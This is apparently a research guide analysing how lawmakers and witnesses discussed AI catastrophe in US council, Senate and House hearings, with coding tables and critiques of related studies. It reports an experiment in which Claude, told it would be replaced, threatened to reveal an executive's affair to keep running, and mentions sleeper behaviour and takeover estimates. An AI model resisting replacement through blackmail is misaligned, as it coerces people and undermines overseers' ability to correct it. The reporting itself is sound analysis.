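Dwyer took the question to be about probability. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Dwyer began with "I don't know", then said it doesn't matter whether the chance is 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level is "remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best".

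That seems unfair to the first part, which is a direct answer and may well be honest. Dwyer's second point is half right. If even 1% is unacceptable, the exact number doesn't affect whether to act, but it still affects how much cost and disruption a law can justify. The third point is the one to pursue, because it is a standard the council could hold OpenAI to. The obvious follow-up is to ask whether OpenAI has made that extremely strong case for the models it is training now, and whether it would show it to anyone.

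Cahill said he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. His answer doesn't establish whether Meta has such a framework. Menin could have asked him to send it, as Kennedy asked Altman to send his list.

Stan reports that staff from all four companies were unable to give a number. This summarizes four separate answers, and Dwyer's and Cahill's differ, so anyone writing about Anthropic or Google should take the exact words from the video. The staff's failure to give a number also doesn't mean that nobody at these companies has an estimate. Amodei had publicly given one of 10–25%, which Toner quoted in her written testimony.

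The former researchers were more willing to give estimates. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the council that "on the current path" he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control, and that this "could end in human extinction". He put the chance of losing control above 50% if nothing changes, but gave no figure for extinction. BKReader's quotation replaces his "I think" with an ellipsis, which makes his opinion read more like a finding.

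Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Stan and Gioino both report the figure, but neither makes clear whether Turner said it at the hearing, so readers should check the video before citing it as testimony. Neither account gives a figure from Kokotajlo.

Part of the difference between the two groups comes from their positions. Coxon, Turner and Kokotajlo speak for themselves, while a company's representative speaks for the company, and any percentage they gave would end up in headlines and possibly in a lawsuit. Coxon had quit his job at Anthropic over these worries, which is good evidence that he is sincere. But people who resign over a danger tend to rate it higher than colleagues who stay, so three former employees are a poor guide to what most researchers think.

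A witness who gives a number also isn't necessarily better informed than one who says "I don't know". Nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so both estimates are personal judgements. The factual claims these witnesses made are more useful, because an investigator could check them against company logs and review records. Kokotajlo told the council that OpenAI took days to find out what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Coxon said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies and that people no longer check it very carefully.

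Jumaane Williams, the city's public advocate, an elected watchdog, asked the companies a different kind of question: which guardrail would they push back against hardest, and why? Lawmakers would learn from an honest answer which rule the companies expect to cost them most. But NYC Public Advocate (2026), his office's press release, explains that the question implied lawmakers should aim for exactly that rule, which gave the representatives a strong reason not to name one. The release includes his question but none of their answers.

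Williams also raised the step that the Senate witnesses had left out of their speeches, that an AI might preserve itself as a means to its other goals. He described a conversation with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about how far an AI might go to do this. A search of the hearing for that argument would find it in the remarks of a lawmaker whose source was a chatbot.

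## Inferring lawmakers' assumptions from their questions

A lawmaker's question is also evidence of what the lawmaker believed before hearing the witnesses. When Blumenthal read out Altman's line about a threat to humanity's existence and suggested that it referred to jobs, he showed what kind of danger he expected before Altman had answered. Such assumptions matter because witnesses mostly talk about what the committee asks.

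If one striking exchange suggests that lawmakers hold an assumption, a reader can usually find another that suggests the opposite. Coding every question by the same rules makes it harder to pick only those that support a preferred conclusion.

### A coding scheme

Each question gets one row with four entries:

- Harm named: what the lawmaker says could go wrong.
- Comparison: any earlier technology, law or event that the lawmaker likens to AI.
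- Remedy presupposed: the fix that the question takes for granted. A senator who asks about the perils of a new agency is already assuming that there may be one.
- Catastrophe: "raised" if the lawmaker brings it up, "accepted" if someone else has brought it up and the question pursues it, "redirected" if the lawmaker mentions it or has just responded to it but asks about a smaller harm, and "ignored" if the question doesn't touch it.

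The label "ignored" describes a question, not the senator's attitude. Blumenthal's first question in May 2023, for example, counts as ignored even though no witness had yet mentioned catastrophe.

A senator's first question is the first non-rhetorical one they ask a witness. The entries can also draw on what the senator says before it in the same turn, but not on earlier opening remarks. For example, Senator Alex Padilla of California asked how OpenAI and IBM made sure that their models served people who speak other languages. He had just said that social media companies spent too little on moderating non-English posts. His row therefore lists unequal service as the harm, social media as the comparison and company investment as the remedy.

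### The first questions of May and July 2023

All 13 senators present in May asked questions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's record for July lists five senators, but Ossoff never speaks, so there are only four first questions.

| Senator | Harm named | Comparison | Remedy presupposed | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **May** | | | | |
| Blumenthal (D) | Wrong answers, for instance about drug interactions | Social media, atomic weapons, the Genome Project, food labels | Independent testing and labels | Ignored |
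| Hawley (R) | Manipulation of voters | Google Search | None | Ignored |
| Durbin (D) | Harms that no company answers for | Section 230 | Liability | Ignored |
| Blackburn (R) | Use of musicians' work without their consent | None | Rights for artists | Ignored |
| Klobuchar (D) | False information about polling places | Section 230 | Company action, then a law | Ignored |
| Graham (R) | Injured people who can't sue | Social media, Section 230 | Lawsuits | Ignored |
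| Coons (D) | Harmful content | Social media | Values built into the model | Ignored |
| Kennedy (R) | The death of everyone; clumsy regulation | None | Left open | Raised |
| Hirono (D) | Harmful requests | None | Refusals by the model | Ignored |
| Padilla (D) | Worse service in languages other than English | Social media | Company investment | Ignored |
| Ossoff (D) | None | None | A law, with its scope to be defined | Ignored |
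| Booker (D) | None in particular | Cars, social media | A specialized agency | Ignored |
| Welch (D) | Loss of privacy, bias, disinformation, copying | Social media, railroads, Wall Street | An agency | Ignored |
| **July** | | | | |
| Blumenthal (D) | Interference in the 2024 election | Atomic energy, the moon landing | None | Redirected |
| Hawley (R) | Control of AI by a few companies | None | None | Ignored |
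| Klobuchar (D) | Fake political videos | None | Something stronger than watermarks | Ignored |
| Blackburn (R) | Loss of control over personal data | Social media | A federal privacy standard | Ignored |

Kennedy's was the only first question to raise catastrophe. In one of the other 16, the lawmaker moved from catastrophe to another subject, and the remaining 15 did not mention it. Social media or Section 230 came up in eight of the 13 questioning turns in May and one of the four in July. Elections were the main harm in two questions at each hearing.

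The sample is only 17 questions from 13 senators, because everyone who asked one in July had also asked one in May. These senators made up 13% of the Senate, and nine of them were Democrats. Coding one question differently would change a share by about 8 percentage points in May and 25 in July, so the July percentages aren't worth quoting.

The counting rules also affect the result. If only the question itself counts, and not the lead-up, references to social media fall from nine to two, Durbin's and Graham's. Looking only at first questions also leaves out some of the most relevant ones. In his second round in July, Blumenthal imagined a superhuman AI that decided "on its own" to make a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply. He then asked whether countermeasures were within human reach, a question that would count as "accepted".

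### AI as social media over again

Section 230, a US law, shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Graham explained his objection to it with a story about a mother who tells a company three times that people are using its app to bully her child. The company never replies, the child dies by suicide, and the family can't sue. He asked the witnesses whether they agreed that "we don't want to do that again", and nobody disagreed.

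The senators had a simple reason to think of social media. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record for May, Durbin says the full committee had unanimously passed four bills on the online abuse of children the week before. In July, Blackburn hoped another child-safety bill would clear the committee within days. Some senators may have compared AI to social media because they were already working on it, without thinking much about whether the two were alike.

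The comparison contains several assumptions, and a senator can hold one without the others. One is that the harm comes from content that reaches people, which two of the May witnesses questioned. Altman told Klobuchar that ChatGPT was different because one person uses it alone and can check or change the text before it spreads. Marcus told Graham that generating content was fundamentally different from reproducing it.

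Marcus's distinction matters legally because Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's words may count as the company's own. Altman didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for AI, and Marcus said that, as far as he knew, nobody could be sure whether it applied. By the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to make sure it didn't apply to AI.

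Another assumption is that Congress's mistake with social media was to wait. This applies at least as well to catastrophic risk, since there may be no chance to correct the mistake afterwards. The usual remedy, letting people sue, applies less well because a lawsuit comes after the injury, although the threat of one can make a company more careful. A senator who wants to avoid repeating the mistake may favour strict rules before release or may only want to let people sue. The remedy column helps to distinguish these positions.

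The same history can also support a warning about loss of control. Russell used social media algorithms as an example of machines pursuing the wrong objective. Blackburn made a similar point in July, when she told Amodei that nobody had intended social media to harm children or put them in touch with drug dealers. But she blamed unforeseen uses, which leads to guardrails on how people use AI. Russell blamed the goal that companies had given the algorithm, which leads to doubts about how developers build AI.

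### Jobs, elections and corporate power

Blumenthal had called the loss of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare" in his opening remarks in May, so he already held this view when he put it to Altman. Attributing it to the whole panel would be a mistake, because none of the 17 first questions was about employment.

Near the end of the session, Hawley read out a list of AI's harms: loss of jobs came first, followed by invasion of privacy, manipulation of behaviour, manipulation of opinions and damage to free elections. He asked "Did I miss anything?" but changed the subject before anyone could answer. Kennedy had already talked about everyone dying and Altman had described his worst fear, but Hawley's list included neither.

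On elections, Hawley cited researchers at MIT and Google who had found that a language model trained on what a group of people read and watch could predict how that group would answer surveys. He worried that campaigns or foreign governments would use such predictions to change how people vote. Klobuchar's office had asked ChatGPT for a tweet to voters about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet ChatGPT wrote directed them to a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. Both senators assumed that AI causes harm by changing what people believe, which doesn't require a superhuman system.

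In July, Blumenthal explained why he was starting with elections: "Nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress." He had just compared AI to atomic energy and called the witnesses' warnings a blaring siren, which is why the row is marked "redirected". His explanation makes the question good evidence of what he thought would move his colleagues, but not of which danger he considered worst, especially since he had mentioned human extinction in his opening remarks.

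Hawley's main fear in July was corporate power. He called a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare". His first question to Amodei was about Google's stake in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that the reported figures, $300 million for at least 10%, were broadly right.

Amodei later said that Anthropic's written principles prohibit its model from producing misinformation. Hawley asked whether they also prohibit it from helping massive companies make a profit. His question assumes that the model will do what its owner wants, so the danger depends on who the owner is. People who warn about loss of control assume instead that even a well-meaning owner may be unable to make the system do what they want. Someone who shares Hawley's assumption can agree that AI is dangerous and still take a warning about loss of control as one more reason to let people sue Google.

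Lawmakers in both parties had this fear. In May Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said it was "really terrifying" how few companies affected so many lives. Altman replied that there were dangers but also benefits, because a few companies at the frontier are easier to watch than many. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but spreading powerful AI among many developers does involve a tradeoff. It reduces each developer's power but gives a regulator more places to look for a dangerous model.

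### Other explanations for a question

Senators don't always write their own questions. Klobuchar credited her test of ChatGPT to "my staff and I", and Hirono joked about whether she still needed her staff after they used AI to write a speech in her style. A polished first question may reflect the office's assumptions rather than the senator's own. Follow-ups are better evidence of what the senator assumes, particularly when the witness has said something unexpected, because staff can't easily script them.

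Lawmakers may also ask questions for the benefit of people outside the room. Blackburn asked about songs in the style of Garth Brooks because she represents Tennessee, where many people make a living from music. Her question doesn't show that she considered copyright more serious than biological weapons. Booker asked Altman why OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, saying he wanted "folks to understand that". The two had already met and Booker seemed to know the answer, so his question isn't evidence of ignorance.

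Committees have fixed remits, so a subject missing from one hearing may have come up in another. The Judiciary Committee deals with courts and copyright, so its members can be expected to ask about lawsuits and songs. Klobuchar also chaired the Rules Committee, which handles election bills. Padilla spent the May hearing going back and forth to another committee's hearing on the government's use of AI. Near the end, Blumenthal said the panel hadn't dealt with national security at all, though he had received many classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee.

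The order of speaking also affects what lawmakers ask. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont, who was called last, said that all his questions had "been asked, really", so his row partly reflects which questions the other 12 had left.

Chairs also choose the witnesses, usually with the senior member of the other party, and their choice affects which questions make sense. Blumenthal told Altman that the subcommittee had wanted him to testify because he had called attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. The May panel had two company representatives and one academic critic. In July, all three witnesses warned of extreme danger. Neither panel included anyone who thought fears of catastrophe were baseless, or anyone who spoke for people AI had already harmed.

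If the choice of witnesses determined the questions, the July panel should have drawn more first questions about catastrophe than the May panel. It drew none, although Blumenthal asked about it in his second round. This weakly suggests that senators chose their topics independently of the witnesses, but four questions are too few to settle it.

Because a lawmaker's question can have so many other explanations, it is safer to infer an assumption only when it turns up in several places. Hawley's concern about corporate power meets that standard, since it appears in his opening remarks, his first question and an improvised follow-up. Kennedy presented his "berserk wing" as a hypothesis in a single question and didn't come back to it, so the record isn't enough to tell whether he believed it.

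### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the AI industry object that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from the harm AI does now. A committee has only a few hours, so discussing extinction leaves less time for scams or biased hiring software. People already harmed by AI can document what happened, while nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance. The distraction may also suit the companies. Altman's proposed licence, for example, was meant for future models and would not have covered the products he was selling.

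One answer to the critics is that the same rules can address both present harms and future risks. Amodei told the senators in July that a testing system could start with misinformation, add biological risks and later cover AI that copies itself. He called it a "scaffolding" for many concerns. This works only if lawmakers require tests for present harms. A law that covered only the most powerful future models would confirm the critics' suspicion.

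Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, makes a related charge after studying all six hearings that the subcommittee held on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. They had 21 witnesses and produced 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach used thematic analysis, which means labelling passages by the idea they express and grouping the labels into broader themes. The passages were up to six lines long. Leach found three understandings that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

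- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies building it serve the nation's values and interests, which Leach calls AI nationalism.

On this account, speculation about benefits is the main reason present harms get less attention. If AI is going to cure cancer, today's harms seem worth accepting, and if nobody can stop AI, there is little point in asking whether to build it.

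Booker told the May hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and later that "there will be no pause". Blumenthal also dismissed a pause in both hearings. Leach argues that a belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to conclude that no law to slow AI would pass. But in May Blumenthal also objected that adversaries were moving ahead, and Booker that no body existed to enforce a pause.

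The study is weaker evidence of how common these ideas were, because Leach gives examples instead of counts and mentions no second coder. Leach also starts from a critical position, treating "AI" as partly a marketing term, assuming that current models only copy patterns, and looking for framings that serve the industry. A researcher looking for such framings will find them in 15 hours of testimony, but needs counts to show that they dominated.

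The study's numbers conflict. It says that ten of 16 participants were industry representatives, but its appendix lists 21 participants and classes only eight of them solely as technology industry. The count reaches ten only by including people such as Marcus and Bengio, whom the appendix classes as both industry and academic. Ten of 16 is 63%, while eight of 21 is 38%. Industry was still the largest group, but the claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it depends on how one counts professors and former employees.

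Two of Leach's quotations omit important context found in the official text. Leach argues that senators repeat the industry's promises without its qualifications, and quotes Blumenthal on curing cancer and stopping climate change. The quotation stops just before Blumenthal calls these "potentially productive uses". Leach also cites Altman's wish to protect small companies and open-source developers as part of a case for "unfettered" development, but in the same answer Altman says some systems may need to be "licensed in a very intense way".

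Fourteen of the 17 first questions concerned things that AI or the companies behind it were already doing, or might do by the 2024 election, so they also don't support the idea that lawmakers neglected present harms to focus on catastrophe. Of the other three, two mentioned no particular harm and one was Kennedy's. None of the 17 was about AI's benefits. Near the end of the May hearing, Marcus remarked that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current risks and thought this appropriate, though he asked the senators to make time for later ones too. Of the four other hearings in Leach's series, one was about journalism and another about election deepfakes.

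Leach has a better case about which present harms got attention. The study mentions energy use and environmental damage, but none of the 17 questions was about either. Marcus brought up the climate cost of training a separate model for every country, but no senator pursued it. Low-paid work did come up in July, when Hawley read out a report that workers in Kenya had earned, on average, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour for screening violent and sexual text for ChatGPT. So some present harms were missing, but most of the time went to elections, songs and lawsuits, and very little to catastrophe.

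Counting questions can answer only part of the objection, because one vivid remark about extinction may influence a law more than ten questions about privacy. To test that, someone would have to compare what senators had asked about with the bills that followed.

### What state committees wrote

Reports by US state committees provide a larger comparison. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the 18 reports these committees had published. They checked each report for the risks listed in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from 65 documents on AI risk, and counted a risk if the report mentioned it even once.

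| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 13% in the text, 16% in the table |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| AI working less well for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The 13% must be an error, because no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%. Three reports would be just under 17%, which fits the table. Even that figure may overstate the attention to catastrophe, since a report that mentioned only ordinary cyberattacks would count.

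None of the 18 reports mentioned the core of the argument about loss of control, which suggests that catastrophe does not dominate official discussion, at least in the states. The reports also rarely mentioned environmental harm, so the committees were neglecting some present harms, and concern about extinction was not the reason.

The comparison is uneven, as Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge. They chose a catalogue built from documents written to classify AI's risks, whereas the committees had other jobs as well. Eleven of the 18 reports listed economic growth as a reason for the committee's work, and ten listed better government services. Some reports are only five pages long, and Vermont's dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Governors set up some of the committees, so the reports don't reflect only lawmakers' views. Most states also have little power over weapons or national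 security, which gives their committees a practical reason to leave those subjects to the federal government.

The study agrees with Leach that the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks and treated the spread of AI as unavoidable. The reports also show the same pattern in who gets invited. New Jersey's committee called for public engagement and inclusivity, but 19 of its 35 outside participants came from industry and only three from civic groups. Neither study can show that different participants would have changed the conclusions. A fairer test would compare states that gave their committees the same task but chose different kinds of witnesses.

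## Judging the part played by questions about China

In Congress, a discussion of AI and national security soon turns to China. Some lawmakers cite China as a reason to oppose safety rules, while others cite it as a reason to add more. Mentioning China doesn't by itself show which side a speaker is on, so a reader has to follow the exchange to see what the speaker wants done.

### Three uses of China

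A speaker may bring up China:

- As a reason not to slow down. The speaker opposes a pause, a licence or a safety rule because China would carry on without one.
- As a reason for security and export controls. The speaker wants to keep American chips, models or data out of Chinese hands.
- As a reason to negotiate. The speaker wants limits that bind both countries, because an American law can't bind China.

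"China is building this too" could introduce any of these, so what follows matters more. It also helps to note which safety question was open before China came up, and whether anyone answered it. Suppose a senator asks whether a model is safe to release and the witness replies that China won't wait. Competition may be a good reason to release the model anyway, but the senator still doesn't know whether it is safe.

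### China in the 2023 Senate hearings

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of May 2023, Graham told Altman that a world organization for AI would never get things right without dealing with "the China part of it". Altman replied that it didn't have to be a world organization, but that some set of controls needed to have global effect. Graham was raising China as a country to negotiate with, but he moved on to military drones before anyone said how to get China to agree.

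Altman had already given Durbin part of an answer. He thought the US could set standards that other countries would have to adopt, because it had power over the companies and the supply of advanced chips. Chip controls can therefore also be a way to get an agreement.

Later, Welch asked what dangers Congress should avoid in creating an AI agency. The first danger Altman named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He still wanted the agency, but a clip of that answer alone would make him look like an opponent of regulation.

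Hawley asked Montgomery whether a six-month pause would help people develop safety standards, and she doubted that it was practical. Blumenthal objected that adversaries were moving ahead, but that doesn't answer Hawley's question. Marcus said the US had to keep up with its rivals in research, but that this was no reason to release a system to 100 million people at once. A company could begin with a million or ten million, he said, and find the problems sooner. No senator took up his distinction between research and release, although it would have let them restrict releases without stopping research.

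Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told Montgomery that China insisted its AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, and that he wanted AI to strengthen open societies and democracy. But he then asked her whether the EU's approach to regulation was the right one, particularly for elections. She said it was, and didn't mention Chinese values. Coons also asked Marcus which international body could bring countries together, and suggested the UN's climate panel as a model because it had given governments a shared account of the facts. Marcus named the UN, UNESCO and the OECD, but said he wasn't qualified to choose.

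Coons moved from a contest over values to domestic rules and then to international talks, and never used China as a reason to hurry. CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that he "fretted" about Chinese models promoting a pro-China "point of view", but the printed record of his question has "core values" instead. Someone who read only the CBS line could easily think he supported racing China.

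In July, China came up more prominently as a security concern. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists AI supply chains and the offshoring of jobs among Hawley's subjects, and according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023), he worried about America's reliance on chips from Taiwan. Safety still came up, as Amodei used the exchange about chip factories to repeat how soon autonomous models might become dangerous.

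Gibson Dunn also reports Russell's view that people had "slightly overstated" China's capabilities. If he was right, the US could spend more time on safety without losing its lead. However, his remark is evidence only about 2023, and the lead may have shrunk since then.

### Beall's two races

The House committee that met on 25 June 2025 exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The hearing's title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", reflected the assumption that the US had to stay ahead. Yet the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025), shows that four of the 14 members who asked questions brought up AI that acts against people or escapes their control. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* as a warning. He said that nobody should release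 American or Chinese AI until they know it is safe.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told the committee that the US was in two races. One was with China for economic, military and political advantage. The other, which he described as "humanity against time", was towards artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the second race, people might lose control of what they build, whichever country builds it.

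Beall used China in all three ways. He wanted the US to win the first race through "deregulation and acceleration" and to stop chip smuggling, citing an estimate that about 100,000 smuggled chips had reached China in a year. He also wanted a secret government programme to test models for loss of control, and he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about limits if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

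The same companies, and often the same models, are involved in both races, so deregulation meant to help the companies win the first could also bring superintelligence sooner. No member asked Beall about this. He came closest to an answer when he said the relative speed of the two countries mattered more than absolute speed. If export controls slow China down, the US can take more care and still stay ahead.

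Beall had prepared a stronger speech than he gave. In the prepared text, he said that superintelligence could bring an "existential crisis", that the race towards it could be survived but not won, and that a treaty might be necessary. When he spoke, he said "crisis" without "existential" and never mentioned a treaty. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, later told him that his testimony made clear that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. He hadn't said "existential" in the room, so she or her staff had probably read the prepared text.

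### Clark's answers

Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient, because "we have to get safety right". He expected that someone could build AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by late 2026 or early 2027. He also described an experiment relevant to the idea that an AI might resist correction, the step most often missing from the Senate speeches. Anthropic had made its model Claude an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails. The emails implied that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace Claude. In some trials, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he kept it running.

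Clark said that models from every major developer did similar things in tests, though nobody had seen this in real use. He concluded that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China". The experiment doesn't support the claim that "we can manage this at home", because the model that tried blackmail came from an American company.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his own computer might turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behaviour and publish what they find, whereas nobody would hear about it in Chinese models. His answer addressed whether Dunn would find out about the behaviour but not whether anyone could stop it. Dunn then asked about hidden "sleeper" behaviour in Chinese AI, which moved the conversation away from his own computer. Clark said that checking one model for it would take an Anthropic team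 about a month, and Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

The most direct question about racing came from Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican. He called safety and speed "conflicting values" and asked Clark how much getting safety right might hurt America's chances of winning. Clark disagreed with the premise. He said people buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, so safety had made the car market bigger and would do the same for AI. He added that Anthropic had seen no tradeoff so far.

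The analogy works for dangers that buyers notice and will pay to avoid, but less well when the harm falls on other people or goes unnoticed until after the sale. Booker had told the Senate in 2023 that most industries resist even reasonable regulation, citing seat-belt laws. "So far" is also an important limit. Amodei, Clark's chief executive, had warned in writing in 2023 that strict testing might slow AI development substantially.

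Johnson said he wanted to believe Clark, then asked Thomas Mahnken, the defence analyst on the panel, whether putting safety first "to too great a degree" could reduce speed. Mahnken said "Absolutely" twice. His answer is weak evidence, since too much of anything is harmful by definition. Johnson could more usefully have asked how many months a given test adds and how many months ahead the US is. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. Clark told another member that China was several years behind in making advanced chips. A lead in chips isn't the same as a lead in models, but with figures like these Johnson could at least have estimated the tradeoff.

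Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* quotes Johnson's question to Clark, omits Clark's answer, and follows the question with Mahnken's reply. It also misquotes "get safety right" as "get to safety, right?" Its readers would think the witnesses simply agreed with Johnson. The official transcript also contains an error. It misattributes one of Beall's answers, about data centres abroad, to Johnson.

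### Did Clark hold back?

People who share Clark's worries about AI criticized him for holding back. The best evidence for their criticism is his exchange with Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, who asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require checks by an outside party, even if these only confirmed that a company had met its own standards. Clark said it was too early, because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. By his own forecast, "powerful AI" might arrive only about six months after that. He also said the question showed the challenge of weighing safety against moving as fast as possible, which is hard to reconcile with his telling Johnson that there was no tradeoff so far.

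Clark was cautious about jobs too. Tokuda had mentioned Amodei's idea of taxing AI revenue to help with the economic disruption, but when Khanna twice asked for ideas about jobs, Clark proposed only collecting data. Beall, who did not represent an AI company, warned that people might become "unemployable".

In Clark's defence, he brought up the blackmail experiment himself in his opening statement, to a committee that had met to discuss China. He challenged Johnson's premise when agreeing would have been easier. He also told Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who asked about AI that does its own research, that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its successor. Clark had reason to be careful, too. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, given its staff's ties to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy,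 a foundation that funds AI safety work. Clark answered that the company's goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

The criticism seems fair about Khanna's question, since Clark could have answered yes to it while the tests were still in development. The stronger charge, that Clark knew of worse dangers and kept quiet, is harder to support because a critic would need Anthropic's internal assessments from the time.

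### Questions left for the record

Members asked about negotiating twice more, and time ran out on both occasions. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted something like a Geneva Convention to limit adversaries' most extreme uses of AI. Mahnken said the world was very far from that. Beall said the US had to know what it wanted on three subjects: the effect of AI on the nuclear balance, weapons that select their own targets, and superintelligence. Moulton's time ended as Beall reached the third, and Moulton asked Clark to reply in writing.

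Tokuda asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system, and whether this could endanger everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". It was probably the best question of the day, because if a Chinese accident could harm Americans, the US has an interest in China's safety as well as in its own lead. She had used most of her time on budget cuts and infrastructure, so she asked for written answers, and the transcript has a blank space for them.

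Moran asked what red line the US could not allow China to cross. Beall said that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors, which would apply equally to an American system. Moran agreed, but changed the meaning of the answer by comparing the moment to America's rise as a superpower and ending with "We have to win this race."

### The phrase wears out

By January 2026 some lawmakers had tired of the language. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, told a House subcommittee that talk of winning the AI race with China had become "commonplace", and asked what strategies lay behind it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* summarizes his worry as being that the words were "losing their impact". Moore himself complained that the strategy was missing and did not object to the aim of winning.

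The same article shows why he might have asked. Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, used the AI race with China to argue for more coal power. Brett Guthrie, also from Kentucky, cited it in support of a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for mineral refineries. Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, used it to attack the Trump administration for allowing some chip sales to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it to "unlock" policies that need judging on their own merits. Ted Cruz described AI as a race with China in 2016, so some lawmakers held this view before hearing any of the witnesses.

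Later in 2026 the House China committee held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", with witnesses from three think tanks. In *Transcript of Representative André Carson’s Opening Statement*, Carson, an Indiana Democrat, wanted the government to punish the theft of American technology and work with the Netherlands and Japan to protect chipmaking secrets. But he also cited the AI race with China to defend immigration, research funding and Anthropic, which he said the Defense Department was trying to put out of business over a contract dispute.

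Carson reversed the usual argument about regulation by saying that if American AI keeps its lead, Americans can decide on the rules, including protection for workers and civil rights. Johnson, by contrast, had worried that safety might make the US lose its lead. Carson's opening statement doesn't mention loss of control.

### Would slowing down help?

Opponents of slowing down argue that an American pause would change who leads in AI but wouldn't stop its development. The strongest systems may bring military and economic power, and the new leader could be a government that uses AI for surveillance and whose companies publish less about their models' failures. Amodei made a similar point about adversaries in his written testimony of 2023. A lead also gives a country time for caution, since it can spend six months on tests if it is two years ahead but not if it is only one month ahead.

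The first argument against racing to build superintelligence is that if nobody can control it, it doesn't matter who builds it first. Fear of coming second also gives every developer a reason to cut tests short, and Chinese officials could justify their haste by pointing to America, just as American officials could by pointing to China.

Moving faster may not even give the US much of a lead. Mahnken described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other people's inventions, and the 2026 hearing was about Chinese companies copying American models. If both accounts are right, every American advance also helps China, and a slower US would slow China down somewhat. But followers can overtake leaders, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the 2025 hearing that China was adding electricity capacity eight times as fast as the US.

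The argument against slowing down is stronger when the concern is misuse or ordinary military competition, where coming second is a real loss. Loss of control is a better reason not to race, unless the leader spends its lead on safety. No member asked Clark whether Anthropic would use a lead that way.

The table shows what happened to the main claims in June 2025. A claim counts as tested if someone offered evidence for it or challenged it.

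| Claim | Speaker | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has weaker safeguards | Clark, Krishnamoorthi | Yes, a little: Krishnamoorthi showed Claude refusing to promote anorexia and DeepSeek's model agreeing |
| Chips reach China despite export controls | Beall | Yes, with an outside estimate |
| Models sometimes act against people to avoid replacement | Clark, Krishnamoorthi | Yes, with experiments |
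| Safety costs speed | Johnson, Mahnken | Challenged by Clark, but nobody gave figures |
| The US can manage the risks at home | Clark | Challenged by Dunn, without a full answer |
| China would overtake a US that slowed down | Mahnken | No |
| China isn't having a similar conversation about risk | Mahnken, as a "suspicion" | No |
| The two countries could verify an agreement | Beall, as a possibility | No: nobody described how |
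| The first country to reach superintelligence will set the world's rules | Torres | No |

Torres's claim matters most, because it assumes that the winner will be able to control what it has built. Beall had told the same committee less than an hour earlier that the winner might not be able to, and no one asked the two men to discuss it.

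## Reading evidence given to UK parliamentary committees

Witnesses before UK committees usually get no time for a statement of their own, so what they say about catastrophe depends heavily on what members ask. Beall had five minutes for his statement to Congress and could bring up uncontrollable AI without waiting for a question.

### Where the record is

Parliament's website has a page for each committee inquiry that links to the video, the transcripts (listed as oral evidence), the written evidence, the committee's letters and its reports. Hansard, Parliament's official report, covers debates, which have no outside witnesses.

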